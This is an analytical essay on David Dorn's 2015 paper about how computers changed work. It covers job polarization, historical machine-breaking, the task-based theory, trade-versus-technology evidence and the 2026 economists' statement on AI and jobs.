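# David Dorn's "The Rise of the Machines: How Computers Have Changed Work" (2015)

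## The paper, its author and its public message

In December 2015 the economist David Dorn published *The Rise of the Machines*, a 31-page essay for general readers on how computers had changed work in rich countries over four decades. Dorn (2015) argued that the common fear that robots and software would soon leave most people without a job was probably exaggerated. Computers had changed which jobs exist and what they pay but, on the evidence Dorn gathered, had not reduced the total amount of work.

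When the essay appeared, Dorn had been Professor of International Trade and Labor Markets at the University of Zurich since September 2014, after five years at the research institute CEMFI in Madrid, according to his curriculum vitae of May 2015 (Dorn, 2015). Much of the essay comes from research listed in the same document. In 2013 Dorn and David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published a study of the growth of low-paid service jobs in the United States, and the two had worked with Gordon Hanson on how Chinese imports affected American workers. Eight of the essay's 22 notes cite work that Dorn co-wrote, and four of its twelve charts draw on the 2013 study with Autor. This is normal for the genre, but it means that Dorn is partly judging his own work when he calls the theory behind that research "an empirical success" (p. 21). He and Autor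 had already presented part of the message to newspaper readers in a 2013 *New York Times* article with a much less soothing title, "How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class".

The UBS International Center of Economics in Society (UBS Center), an institute attached to the university's economics department, published the paper. The Swiss bank UBS made the founding donation in 2012, on its 150th anniversary, and the university named the institute after the bank. The Center aims to fund economic research in Zurich and to bring academics together with business, politics and the wider public. Its Public Papers serve the second aim by presenting research in a short, readable form for people outside the field. Dorn's was the fourth, after issues on China, financial crises and leadership. In his author's note, Dorn credits the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Spanish science ministry with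 part of the research funding.

A *task* is a single activity within a job, such as filing a record or calming a customer. An *occupation* is a kind of job, such as receptionist or machine operator, and nearly every occupation mixes several tasks. *Automation* means that a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do. This may or may not eliminate the occupation. A receptionist whose filing moves onto a computer, for example, still has to calm customers. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. It can fall, for example from 65% to 60%, even if every worker keeps a job.

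### The thesis and its limits

Dorn argues that total employment holds up as work is automated, but that the mix of jobs becomes more unequal. People leave the sectors that automate most and find work in others, some of which the new technology creates. Machines do well-defined, repeatable work better than people, and many of the factory and clerical jobs that consisted of such work have gone for good. These jobs tended to pay middling wages, so employment shifts toward the top and bottom of the pay scale, a pattern that economists call polarization. Dorn concludes that governments should worry less about mass unemployment and more about skills and inequality.

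The first half is narrower than it may sound, because Dorn does not claim that workers were doing well. He opens the essay (p. 4) by reporting that since 2000 the share of people holding a job had fallen in many rich countries, while average wage growth had slowed or turned negative. The recession of 2007–2009 explains an important part of this, but the American employment rate had been falling for several years before it. Dorn denies that computers were to blame, and he later attributes some of the American job losses to imports from China.

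The second half also has a less obvious limit. Dorn mentions on page 4 that the labour share had been falling for at least three decades, but he doesn't pursue the subject. The rest of the essay explains inequality between workers, for instance a manager and a cleaner, which has little to do with the split between workers and owners. When asked about inequality in a later interview, the University of Zurich's *Digitalization in the Labor Market and the Consequences for Society*, Dorn discusses the shift from earned income to capital income before he turns to wages. Someone who read only the 2015 essay would get a somewhat milder picture of who gains from automation.

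The argument is roughly chronological. Dorn starts with a dispute about the pace of technology, then uses the spinning wheel and the power loom to ask how earlier machines affected employment, before turning to the computer and the alarm it caused in the 1970s. In the middle of the essay, he compares two theories of which workers computers help and which they replace, sets out the evidence for polarization, and tries to separate the effect of computers from that of foreign trade. He then gives advice on education before asking whether any of this will stay true as technology improves.

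### Two forecasts that Dorn does not accept

The opening dispute is between people who think technology is about to speed up and people who think it is running out of steam.

Dorn puts Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both of MIT's business school, on the first side. They wrote *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In Dorn's account, they expect cheap and versatile computers to transform rich economies even more than the Industrial Revolution did. A firm keeps a worker only as long as no machine can do the job for less, so the cost of the machine sets a ceiling on the wage. The floor is the least the worker will accept, which economists call the reservation wage. Suppose a clerk will not work for less than $12 an hour. If a machine does the same work for $20 an hour, the firm and the clerk can agree on a wage between $12 and $20. If the machine does it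 for $8, no wage is acceptable to both, and the clerk joins a growing number of unemployed people.

Society as a whole would be richer in this future, since cheap robots lower the cost of production. But most of the gain would go to a small group who own the machines, while a much larger group would lose their livelihoods. This is other people's main worry, but Dorn sounds fairly detached about it, calling it an interesting intellectual exercise to think about policies for such a society.

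The forecast rests on two assumptions, which Dorn separated more clearly a year later when he spoke to the Swiss weekly *Weltwoche*. He told Gygi (2016), in *Die Vorteile werden überwiegen*, that computing power must keep getting drastically cheaper and that machines must become able to do an ever wider range of work. He called the first assumption disputed and the second especially problematic. The second seems the right one to question, because a processor that costs almost nothing still doesn't threaten a job it cannot do.

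Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, holds nearly the opposite view. He dates the great age of invention from the early 1870s to the early 1970s. It brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and central heating, modern drugs and plastics, the telephone and the cinema. American output per head grew fastest near the end of this period, at an average of 2.5% a year between 1950 and the oil crisis of 1973. Over the next four decades it grew by 1.6% a year. Income doubles in about 28 years at the earlier rate, but takes about 44 years at the later one. Gordon argues that growth slowed because progress used to come from many fields and has since come mostly from computers. He expects it to slow further, because fundamentally new discoveries get harder to find.

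Dorn sides with neither camp, because both extrapolate from a trend and nobody has a good record of predicting breakthroughs. He asks who would have foreseen the smartphone thirty years earlier. A slowdown in growth may not last, and computer prices may not keep falling. He therefore looks at how machines have affected employment, over several centuries for machinery in general and three to four decades for computers. He also looks at what people at the time said machines would do, which a historian can check against what happened.

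This is sensible, but it still involves some extrapolation. Expecting employment to recover because it recovered before also extends a trend, though a different one. Dorn partly protects himself by claiming only that past patterns "may usefully guide expectations" about the near future (p. 4). His approach also doesn't depend on who is right about the speed of technological progress. If Gordon is right, there is less disruption to fear. If Brynjolfsson and McAfee are right about the technology, it still matters whether workers replaced by machines find something else to do, and Dorn has evidence on this.

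Dorn leaned more toward the skeptics than the essay suggests. He told Gygi that the predicted wave of technology was a "Euphorie" and that people considerably overestimated what was coming. He cited research with Autor and others which found that, apart from the computer-making industry itself, industries that used computers heavily had not gained much more in productivity than the rest. In the later University of Zurich interview, he went further and said that technological change had slowed considerably since the 1970s, which is close to Gordon's position. He added that major breakthroughs would be welcome, since a richer society has more means to help people on stagnating incomes.

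### How Dorn pitched it

The essay has pictures but no equations. A full column on spinning begins with a woman and a hand spindle on a Greek wine jug of about 490 BC and ends with an English mill in 1834. According to the captions, a spinning jenny with 60 spindles could replace about 25 hand spinners, and the later "Mule Jenny" could replace about 175. (The caption gives the mule only 14 spindles, which is probably a misprint.) The essay also reproduces a 1978 magazine cover about computers and unemployment. A one-page box of Swiss data, drawn from a study in the Center's working paper series, shows local readers that the pattern is not just American.

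The title "The Rise of the Machines" sounds like a film about killer robots and nearly matches the name of a 2003 *Terminator* film. Dorn distances himself from the phrase with quotation marks and a "so-called" in the first line of the abstract, then argues that no takeover is under way. The title is a good way to attract readers to a paper on occupational employment shares, but it also draws attention to the fear that the paper is meant to calm.

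The two pull-quotes give readers who skim an even more reassuring message. In one (p. 13), Dorn recommends "a healthy skepticism" towards claims that robots are about to take over. In the other (p. 24), he says that humans are still better than machines at solving problems, being creative and dealing with other people. Both reappear under "Key implications" on the Center's web page for the paper. Neither mentions inequality, which is half of the thesis and the part Dorn wants policymakers to act on. The abstract, however, covers both halves of the thesis.

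Dorn is careful in most of the paper. He writes that a large and imminent fall in the demand for human labour is "far from certain" (p. 4), that long-term predictions are "notoriously difficult" (p. 7), and that fears of mass unemployment are "likely" exaggerated (p. 28). He is bolder on page 13, where he writes that today's technology enthusiasts will, "more likely than not", turn out within a few decades to be the next victims of the *Luddite fallacy*. He uses this term, which refers to the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early 19th century, for the mistake of predicting that new machines will cause lasting mass unemployment. It often rests on the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work.

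These statements are logically consistent. Someone who gives mass unemployment a 30% chance can say both that it is far from certain and that people who predict it will probably be wrong. But the sentence on page 13 is a long-term forecast, and Dorn had warned against those six pages earlier. It also rests mainly on a list of earlier forecasters who were mistaken. That list is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it is weaker evidence about whether the next machine will resemble the last one. A few decades from 2015 means around 2035 or 2045, so the forecast still has a long time to run.

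### Where the paper went

The UBS Center gave the essay a page in a 16-page publication of its own. The notice, titled *The Rise of the Machines*, consists of the abstract and the pull-quote about human creativity, one of two in the essay.

A French version, *La montée en puissance des machines* (Dorn, 2016), followed in June 2016 in the *Revue française des affaires sociales*, a social policy journal of the French health ministry. It keeps the main argument and the forecast about the Luddite fallacy, though "more likely than not" becomes "probablement". It omits the spinning pictures, the Swiss box and a passage on machine learning, the technique by which computers infer rules from examples. That passage is the only place in the English version where Dorn names a development that might overturn his account, so he seems more certain in the French version. The abstract, which most people read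 first, says in both French and English that employment has steadily declined since the Industrial Revolution. The article argues the opposite, so this is presumably a slip in drafting or translation.

The Center used the title again for "The Rise of the Machines", a one-day forum in Zurich on November 7, 2016. The printed programme, the UBS Center's *The Rise of the Machines* (2016), lists the writer Jeremy Rifkin for the opening lecture and David Autor for the closing one. It also lists the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as chair of one panel and a speaker on another. Dorn is not listed as a speaker, chair or moderator, though he may have been in the audience. His later curriculum vitae, Dorn (2023), lists lectures at the Center's forum in 2018 and 2020 but none in 2016.

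Dorn's argument was presented at the event anyway. Wyler (2016), in *The rise of the machines*, the Center's own account of the day, reports that Autor made much the same two points: new technology keeps creating work, but middle-income jobs disappear while poorly paid and highly paid ones multiply. Autor and Dorn had done much of the underlying research together, which is enough to explain the similarity. Wyler mentions neither Dorn nor the essay, and the shared title is not enough to show that one led to the other.

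## Why machines did not end work, and whether that argument still holds

Dorn makes the case against fears of mass unemployment mainly on pages 8 to 13, before going into any detail about computers. The argument has five steps:

1. Machines take over tasks, and some of the people who did them lose their jobs.
2. The total amount of work in an economy is not fixed.
3. New technology creates jobs elsewhere, by giving rise to new industries and by making goods cheaper.
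4. So employment moves from one industry to another and does not disappear.
5. So forecasts of lasting mass unemployment deserve doubt, especially as earlier ones were wrong.

Few economists would dispute the first two. Most of the difficulty is in getting from the third to the fourth.

### Spinning wheels, ribbon looms and Luddites

Dorn's historical cases come from textiles. In 1412 the city council of Cologne refused to let a merchant named Walter Kesinger build a spinning wheel like one he had seen in Italy, because many spinners would lose their livelihood. By the 17th century weavers had a loom that could make up to 24 ribbons at once instead of one. The German emperor banned it in 1685 to protect ribbon weavers, and many other European rulers did the same. But craftsmen in Basel, just outside the empire, adopted the loom and could produce at much lower cost than their German competitors.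 Opposition to the ban grew, and the empire dropped it in the mid-18th century.

Basel is a good example of why a ban fails to protect jobs when neighbouring places don't adopt one too. It is weaker evidence that the loom created work overall, since Basel presumably took some of its new work from German weavers.

In the late 18th century, the spinning jenny and the power loom moved production from homes to factories, where one worker could make what had previously taken dozens. The unemployed workers who protested, and in some cases attacked factories, became known as Luddites after their alleged leader, Ned Ludd. The government made machine breaking a capital crime and suppressed the movement. Dorn grants that the workers were right about the short run, because many did lose their jobs, but the long-term fall in employment that people feared did not happen.

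The mistake, on this account, was to think of work as a fixed amount, which economists call the *lump of labour fallacy*.

### Where the other jobs come from

Dorn describes two ways a machine that replaces workers can still add jobs. It can create new industries, such as the one that built spinning machines and power looms. It can also add jobs through its effect on prices, which he thinks is probably more important.

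In an invented example, a household spends $100 a month, with $40 going on four garments at $10 each and $60 on everything else. People make all of these things by hand for $10 an hour, so the household's spending pays for ten hours of work. Then a machine cuts the price of a garment to $5, of which $3 pays for labour and $2 goes to the machine's owner. The household still buys four garments and spends the $20 it saves on restaurant meals. The owner also spends the $8 from the machine on meals.

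| Hours of work paid for (illustration) | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Making the garments | 4 | 1.2 |
| Everything else the household buys | 6 | 8 |
| What the machine's owner buys | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Clothing workers lose 2.8 hours, and cooks and waiters gain the same amount. If the household bought eight cheap garments instead of four, the total would still be ten hours, but fewer hours would move out of clothing. Either way, people are richer, because the same ten hours of work now produce more.

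The total stays at exactly ten because the example assumes that every dollar ends up paying for somebody's time. It also assumes that a clothing worker can immediately become a cook.

Even in this optimistic version, wages' share of income falls from 100% to about 93% ($100 out of $108), though no work has disappeared. So a falling labour share, which the essay leaves unexplained, is compatible with Dorn's claim about employment. In later research, Dorn, Autor and others offered one explanation, that sales moved towards very productive "superstar" firms that spend a relatively small part of their revenue on wages.

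### The British figures

Dorn uses Bank of England data for the United Kingdom from 1855 to 2015 to show that employment held up. Unemployment jumped after the First World War, in the Great Depression, in the 1970s and after the recent financial crisis, but it has no long-run trend. Since a change in the definition of unemployment could hide a trend, he also gives the share of the whole population in work, which stayed at around 50% for most of the period. The kinds of jobs people did changed greatly. Agriculture's share of workers fell from a large majority two centuries ago to a few percent now, and people moved into industries such as healthcare, finance and entertainment, whose growth was hard to foresee.

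Dorn also cites a 1978 cover story on computers and unemployment in the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which reported a British union leader's prediction that computers would replace most jobs by 2000. British unemployment was about 6% in 1978, 2000 and 2015. These three dates make the record look somewhat better than it was, because the rate was roughly twice as high for much of the 1980s. But even then, Britain was nowhere near losing most of its jobs.

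*Der Spiegel* was wrong, but it did not commit the lump of labour fallacy. By Dorn's own account, the magazine argued that, unlike earlier machines, computers would create few new jobs, either in making computers or elsewhere. This is a claim about the third step, and it could have been true. Dorn's other term, the *Luddite fallacy*, applies whatever the forecaster's reasons. But you can only apply it once you know that the prediction was wrong, so it is not much use against a forecast whose outcome is still unknown.

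The British series also starts too late to cover most of the Luddites' working lives. Dorn introduces it as data from the country where the Luddites protested, but it begins in 1855, about four decades after their attacks of 1811–16. Someone who was 20 during the attacks would have been around 60 by then.

The steady 50% also combines groups whose employment moved in opposite directions. Since 1855, British children have left work for school, far more people have lived long enough to retire, and married women have taken paid jobs in large numbers. These changes don't show that machines pushed anyone out of work, but the flat total can't rule it out, because a rise in one group can offset a fall in another.

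Finally, the series counts people, not hours worked. According to Caprettini and Voth (2018), *Rage against the machines*, full-time working hours fell from about 3,500 to 2,000 a year over the last 200 years, a drop of more than 40%. This is mostly good news, because people took part of the gain from machines as free time. Still, Dorn's claim that computers and machines left the overall amount of work intact fits the number of jobs better than the number of hours.

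### How long is the short run?

Even if workers eventually find other work, how long that takes matters a great deal. Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth, economists at Dorn's university, studied the Captain Swing riots, which took place before the British series begins. Their summary for the UBS Center covers some 3,000 outbreaks of unrest in the English countryside between 1830 and 1832. The rioters burned farmhouses and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing, but most of all they destroyed threshing machines. Threshing grain by hand had been the main winter work there, and a machine driven by horses or water could finish in weeks what had kept labourers busy for months.

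No register of threshing machines existed, so the two economists searched 60 newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements for the sale or lease of farms, which listed the farms' machinery. They found 549 that mentioned a threshing machine, in 466 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26% in parishes with such advertisements and 14% elsewhere. The probability of an attack on machinery was 6.4% and 3% respectively.

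The places that bought machines may have been restless for some other reason. Historians have blamed the riots on Irish labourers, the 1830 revolution in Paris and the running of poor relief, and Joel Mokyr and colleagues argued in 2015 that accounts of the period greatly exaggerated the role of machines. To address this, Caprettini and Voth looked at soil and water, because early machines were only economical for wheat and were more attractive where a stream could drive them. Parishes with good wheat land and plenty of flowing water adopted more machines and had more riots. This makes it more likely that the machines were a cause, though wheat country may have differed in other ways.

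Threshing machines had begun to spread during the Napoleonic Wars, which ended in 1815, and the riots came fifteen years later. The study measures riots, not how long individual labourers were out of work, so it is only indirect evidence of hardship. But it suggests that the "short run" could take up a large part of someone's working life.

It also suggests that the machines caused little trouble in parishes close to a large, thriving town, where labourers could easily find other work, and that the risk was higher in remote places. Weaker evidence suggests that generous local poor relief also helped. So Dorn's fourth step, that employment moves, seems to need the condition that other jobs are within reach. Dorn reports a modern case of the same problem on page 23: American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports were so slow to find new ones that total employment fell.

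### If machines can do the new work too

Slow adjustment is a serious problem but is compatible with Dorn's thesis about the long run. A more basic objection is that the new work may go to machines rather than people.

If restaurants no longer needed any staff, the $28 that the household in the example spent on cooks and waiters would no longer pay for anyone's work, and the total would fall from 10 hours to 7.2. Everything Dorn says about demand would still be true, since cheaper clothes would still lead people to buy more meals, and there would be more cooking to do. The amount of work would not be fixed, but machines would do the additional work. Showing that the lump of labour is a fallacy therefore does not show that people will stay employed.

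The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief made a version of this argument in 1983, in a passage that Caprettini and Voth quote. He accepted that the fear of the Lancashire weavers had receded, which he attributed to the new factories' need for skilled workers to operate "complex (but dumb) machines". But he saw good reasons to think that the fear would not recede again. If people were still needed because the machines were dumb, then cleverer machines are a reason to worry, and the earlier history is little comfort. Leontief was at least early, since the next three decades of computers did not produce the unemployment he had in mind.

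Dorn knew of the objection, since Brynjolfsson and McAfee's forecast depends on it. But he only doubts that the technology will advance that far, and doesn't argue that people would keep their jobs if it did.

Dorn's best reply is probably that spending moves towards whatever machines do badly. As machine-made things get cheaper, they take up less of a household's budget, which leaves more for things that still need a person. That is how farming could shrink to a few percent of employment without leaving most people idle. Machines could therefore take over a very large part of today's work and still leave plenty of paid work, as long as people wanted enough of the things that machines can't do well. Employment would collapse only if machines did nearly everything that people are willing to pay for, and did it more cheaply than people.

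Some economists would go further and say that people will have work even then. As long as machines are scarce, it is most profitable to use them where their advantage is largest and leave the remaining work to humans. This is correct, but it doesn't prevent wages from being very low. If the remaining work pays $3 an hour, a clerk who won't work for less than $12 won't take it.

So the objection is logically valid, and the history of the textile industry cannot refute it. How much it matters in practice depends on how much work machines still do badly, which is a question about technology rather than past labour markets.

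### The dispute in 2026

Brynjolfsson is still on the other side of the argument, and many more people have joined him. On July 13, 2026, he, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

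The four-sentence statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The opportunities include major gains in living standards, and the risks include "large-scale job displacement", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the center's co-directors signed the statement, and MIT News names them as Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor, Dorn's closest collaborator on this subject. Autor's signature need not mean that he has changed his mind about the past or that he expects mass unemployment. The statement is full of "may" and "could", so someone who thinks a collapse in employment is "far from certain", as Dorn put it in 2015, could sign it without contradiction. The signatories also disagree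 about how much AI will do. Brynjolfsson had earlier told Fortune (2026) that many of Acemoglu's projections on AI and productivity puzzled him.

The emphasis on speed is new. Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but that "AI may give us only a few years". This argument does not assume that the amount of work is fixed. The history of threshing machines lends it some support, since even fifteen years was not enough time to adapt in remote parishes.

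Dorn's view still had plenty of support among economists. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to a Platformer article excerpted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is very small, but "no net change" is roughly the thesis of Dorn's 2015 essay.

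So far, American employment figures also fit Dorn's account much better than a forecast of mass unemployment. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reported that the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The cut means little, because the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change is about 122,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

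The unemployment rate, however, leaves out people who have given up looking for work. To count as unemployed, a person without a job must generally be available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, so the rate can fall when people stop looking. Rainey thinks this happened in November, when the labour force shrank by about 178,000, and adds that it shrank by a million over the year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, disputes the yearly number. The Bureau adopted new population estimates in January 2026 without revising the earlier months, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. With consistent estimates, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year.

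In October, 7.1 million Americans were unemployed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted another 6.0 million who wanted a job but did not meet the definition of unemployed. Including them would raise that month's unemployment rate from 4.1% to about 7.4%. Even then, most people who want to work would have jobs.

Jobs can also get worse while the unemployment rate is low. Official statistics count anyone who did any paid work during the survey week as employed, and 4.8 million people in October were working part time because they could not get full-time hours. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's hourly pay bought less than a year earlier.

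The unemployment rate also can't show how AI has affected employment, because it would be about 4% whether AI had hardly any effect or had destroyed many jobs while other employers created as many. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, which looks like an example of Dorn's first channel. The July statement is about the next ten years, and if Korinek is right about the speed, unemployment could be low in 2026 and high a few years later.

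## Routine tasks and the decline of middle-wage jobs

The jobs people do can change greatly even when the unemployment rate stays steady. Dorn sets out to explain these changes on pages 14 to 23.

### Skills or tasks

In the 1990s economists noticed that the pay gap between university graduates and other workers had grown quickly during the 1980s in the United States and several other rich countries. A leading explanation was *skill-biased technological change*, the idea that new technology makes all workers more productive, but educated workers most of all, so firms want more of them. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz of Harvard argued that technology had raised demand for educated workers throughout the 20th century. Rising education had also increased the supply of skilled workers, but in the 1980s that supply grew more slowly in the United States while demand kept growing, and graduates'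 relative pay rose.

This doesn't explain what a computer does for a graduate that it doesn't do for anyone else. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied firms that were introducing computers and concluded that a worker's tasks mattered, and not education as such. Their hypothesis, *task-biased technological change*, distinguishes three kinds of task:

- *Routine tasks* follow exact steps that a programmer can write down in advance, such as making identical car bodies or filing records by fixed rules. Computers and robots replace the people who do them.
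- *Abstract tasks* call for problem solving, creativity or leadership. Computers do them badly but help the people who do them. An engineer who designs bridges, for example, can calculate loads much faster.
- *Manual tasks* combine fine movement, visual recognition and spoken communication, and need little schooling. Waiters, hairdressers and repair workers do many of them, and computers neither replace these workers nor help them much.

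Dorn uses "routine" more narrowly than "repetitive". Cleaning hotel rooms is repetitive but not routine, because every guest leaves the towels, pillows and pens in different places. A robot would have to find each object, recognise it and judge whether it was clean. It would also have to deal with guests' belongings. A cleaner knows at once to throw away a pizza box and keep a jewellery box, but Dorn considered this distinction a major obstacle for a machine (p. 16).

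An engineer gains under either hypothesis, but the predictions differ for people without a degree. If education is what matters, cleaners should do worse than clerks, who usually have more schooling, but if tasks are what matter, cleaners should do better.

### The shrinking middle

The economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning pointed out that routine jobs in factories and offices tend to pay less than management and more than cleaning. If computers replace routine workers, employment should therefore polarize, shifting from middle-wage jobs toward high-wage and low-wage ones.

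Dorn reports that production workers, machine operators and clerical workers did a roughly steady 37–38% of American work from 1950 to 1980, but only 28% by 2005. Managerial and professional jobs grew rapidly, and low-paid service jobs have grown since the 1980s. The share of other manual jobs, in farming, mining, construction, repair and transport, fell until 1990 and then stabilised, so being hard to automate did not protect every occupation.

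Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons found a similar pattern in Europe between 1993 and 2006. They sorted occupations into three groups by pay, and the middle group lost employment share in all 16 countries they studied. These countries had very different industries and labour laws, so a purely local explanation is unlikely. But the shared decline doesn't show that computers were the cause, because all 16 countries also faced cheap imports in this period.

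In Switzerland, Andreas Beerli and Ronald Indergand found that production and clerical jobs shrank between 1980 and 2010, while managers' share of Swiss-born workers rose from about 6% to around 11%. Low-paid service and sales jobs grew only slightly, so most of the shift was toward better-paid work. They also found polarization among immigrants, and think the changing demand for labour helps explain why new arrivals became better educated.

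Fewer middle-wage jobs need not mean fewer middle-income households, because household income also depends on the number of earners and other factors. An OECD paper, *Job polarisation and the middle class*, found that polarization had not reduced the share of middle-income households across 18 countries. The income that a given job brought changed more, as middle- and high-skill jobs increasingly failed to provide the relative standing that people associated with them.

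### Why cleaners' pay did not fall

Between 1980 and 2005, employment and wages in the United States grew faster in the lowest-paid occupations than in middle-wage ones, mostly because of low-skilled service jobs. The rise in service pay is surprising because clerks who lose their jobs may apply for work as cleaners and waiters, which increases competition for those jobs. Computers haven't made cleaners any more productive, so the added competition should lower their pay.

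Autor and Dorn argue that demand for services grew as well, because computers made goods cheaper and consumers spent part of the savings on services. If this demand grows faster than the number of people looking for service work, pay rises despite the extra competition.

Their 2013 article gives a more exact condition, which compares two elasticities of substitution. One measures how readily firms switch between routine workers and computers when their relative price changes, and the other measures how readily consumers switch between goods and services. If firms switch more readily than consumers do, falling computer prices eventually move low-skilled workers into services and raise service pay relative to routine pay. If consumers switch more readily, they mainly buy more goods as goods get cheaper, and service workers don't see that relative gain. For service pay to keep up with managers'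 pay too, the consumers' elasticity must be no higher than one, which means that people don't spend a larger share of their income on goods when goods get cheaper.

This is plausible, since few people would give up childcare because televisions had become cheap. But it makes wages a weak test of the theory, because pay at the bottom can rise, stagnate or fall depending on how strongly demand grows. Dorn reports that all three happened in different countries and periods (p. 18). The employment prediction is more specific and gives a better reason to believe the theory.

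### Computers or Chinese imports?

Chinese factories began to compete with American ones on a large scale while computers were spreading through American offices. National figures can't easily separate the two, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, compared local labour markets from 1980 to 2007. Their method has five steps:

1. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which people travel to work.
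2. They gave each occupation a score for routine intensity, ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A), where R, M and A rate its routine, manual and abstract tasks on a scale from 0 to 10. They counted an occupation as routine if it fell in the top third of the scores, weighted by employment.
3. They measured a zone's exposure to computers by the share of its workers in routine occupations. To keep recent local events out of the measure, they used only the part they could predict from the zone's industries in 1950.
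4. They measured exposure to China by dividing the growth in Chinese imports among zones, according to who made the competing goods. Imports rose by $3,490 per worker between 2000 and 2007 in the zone around Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, but by only $490 around New Orleans. To exclude changes in American demand, they used the growth in Chinese sales to eight other rich countries.
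5. They estimated how employment changed with each kind of exposure while holding the other constant.

The method works because the two kinds of exposure barely overlap geographically. Makers of furniture, toys and clothing faced the most Chinese competition and clustered in a few states, such as Tennessee and North Carolina. Routine work was common around the Great Lakes, but also in New York and Los Angeles, which have many banks and insurers. Weighted by population, the correlation between the two measures was almost exactly zero. Autor and Dorn had earlier found that zones with more routine work adopted more computers, so the measure in step 3 can stand in for computer adoption.

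The estimates cover 1990 to 2007. The table gives them as the difference between a heavily exposed zone (75th percentile) and a lightly exposed one (25th percentile).

| Change per decade, in percentage points of the working-age population | More routine work | More Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract jobs | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Routine jobs | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Manual jobs | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| All jobs | −0.8 | −0.9 |

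Autor and colleagues conclude that imports reduced total employment while computers only changed its mix, and Dorn repeats this in the essay (p. 23). The two figures in the bottom row are almost the same, but only the import figure is statistically significant. The computer figure has a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss, nothing at all or a small gain. When the three economists measured routine work separately inside and outside manufacturing, the estimated effect on total employment was slightly positive, though again not significant.

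These estimates provide no clear evidence that computers reduced employment, but they don't rule it out. Dorn accurately writes that routine-intensive areas had no "significant overall job loss" (p. 23). His conclusion that computers have "little impact on overall employment" (p. 28) is somewhat more confident than the estimates justify.

The essay does not mention that women are an exception to this result. Their employment rate fell by a significant 1.8 percentage points more per decade in zones with a lot of routine work. Among men, gains in abstract jobs offset the loss of routine ones, but the study found no such gain for women. Most of the women without jobs were not looking for work, so they would not have shown up in the unemployment rate.

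The method also can't detect anything that affects all zones equally, because it compares zones with one another. More data would not change this. If computers had destroyed 2% of the jobs in every zone, the comparison would show no effect. It would also miss jobs that cheaper goods created across the whole country. To estimate a national total from local differences, an economist has to add assumptions about how zones trade with each other and how people move between them.

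### Industrial robots

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used a similar comparison of commuting zones in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) and did find job losses. They looked only at industrial robots, which are a much narrower technology than computers and are mainly meant to do work that factory workers would otherwise do. Employment and wages fell in the zones whose industries adopted the most robots. Using a model of trade between zones, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

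This goes against the essay, which reports that European research had found no notable fall in employment from computers or robots (p. 23). But the United States added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the total job loss was small. Dorn's general claim can still hold, though it would be harder to defend if a much more common technology had the same effect.

### Did computers hollow out the middle?

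Computers may not have reduced total employment, and they may not have caused the decline in middle-wage jobs either. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, published a month before Dorn's essay, Bessen (2015) reported that American occupations that used computers more had grown faster since 1980, by about 0.9% a year for an occupation with average computer use. This was true even of routine and middle-wage occupations. When he split occupations by computer use for 2000 to 2013, he found polarization only among those that used computers less.

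Bank tellers are Dorn's best-known example. Cash machines took over much of their routine work, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and from 2000 the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2% a year.

The person who uses a computer is often not the person it replaces. An accountant with a spreadsheet may do the work of two bookkeepers who don't use one. Bessen found a similar effect: an occupation grew more slowly when *other* workers in its industry used computers. This nearly cancels the faster growth of occupations that use computers, leaving a net change in total employment of −0.07% a year. He therefore agrees with Dorn that computers have barely changed the total amount of work. But because well-paid workers use computers most, he concludes that computers shifted jobs from low-paid to well-paid occupations, with no special harm to middle-wage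 ones.

In a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt criticized the task-based theory on timing and wages. They argued that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since at least 1950, long before desktop computers. This is compatible with Dorn's steady 37–38% for routine jobs, because they classify jobs by pay rather than by routineness, and some of the shrinking middle-wage jobs were presumably not routine.

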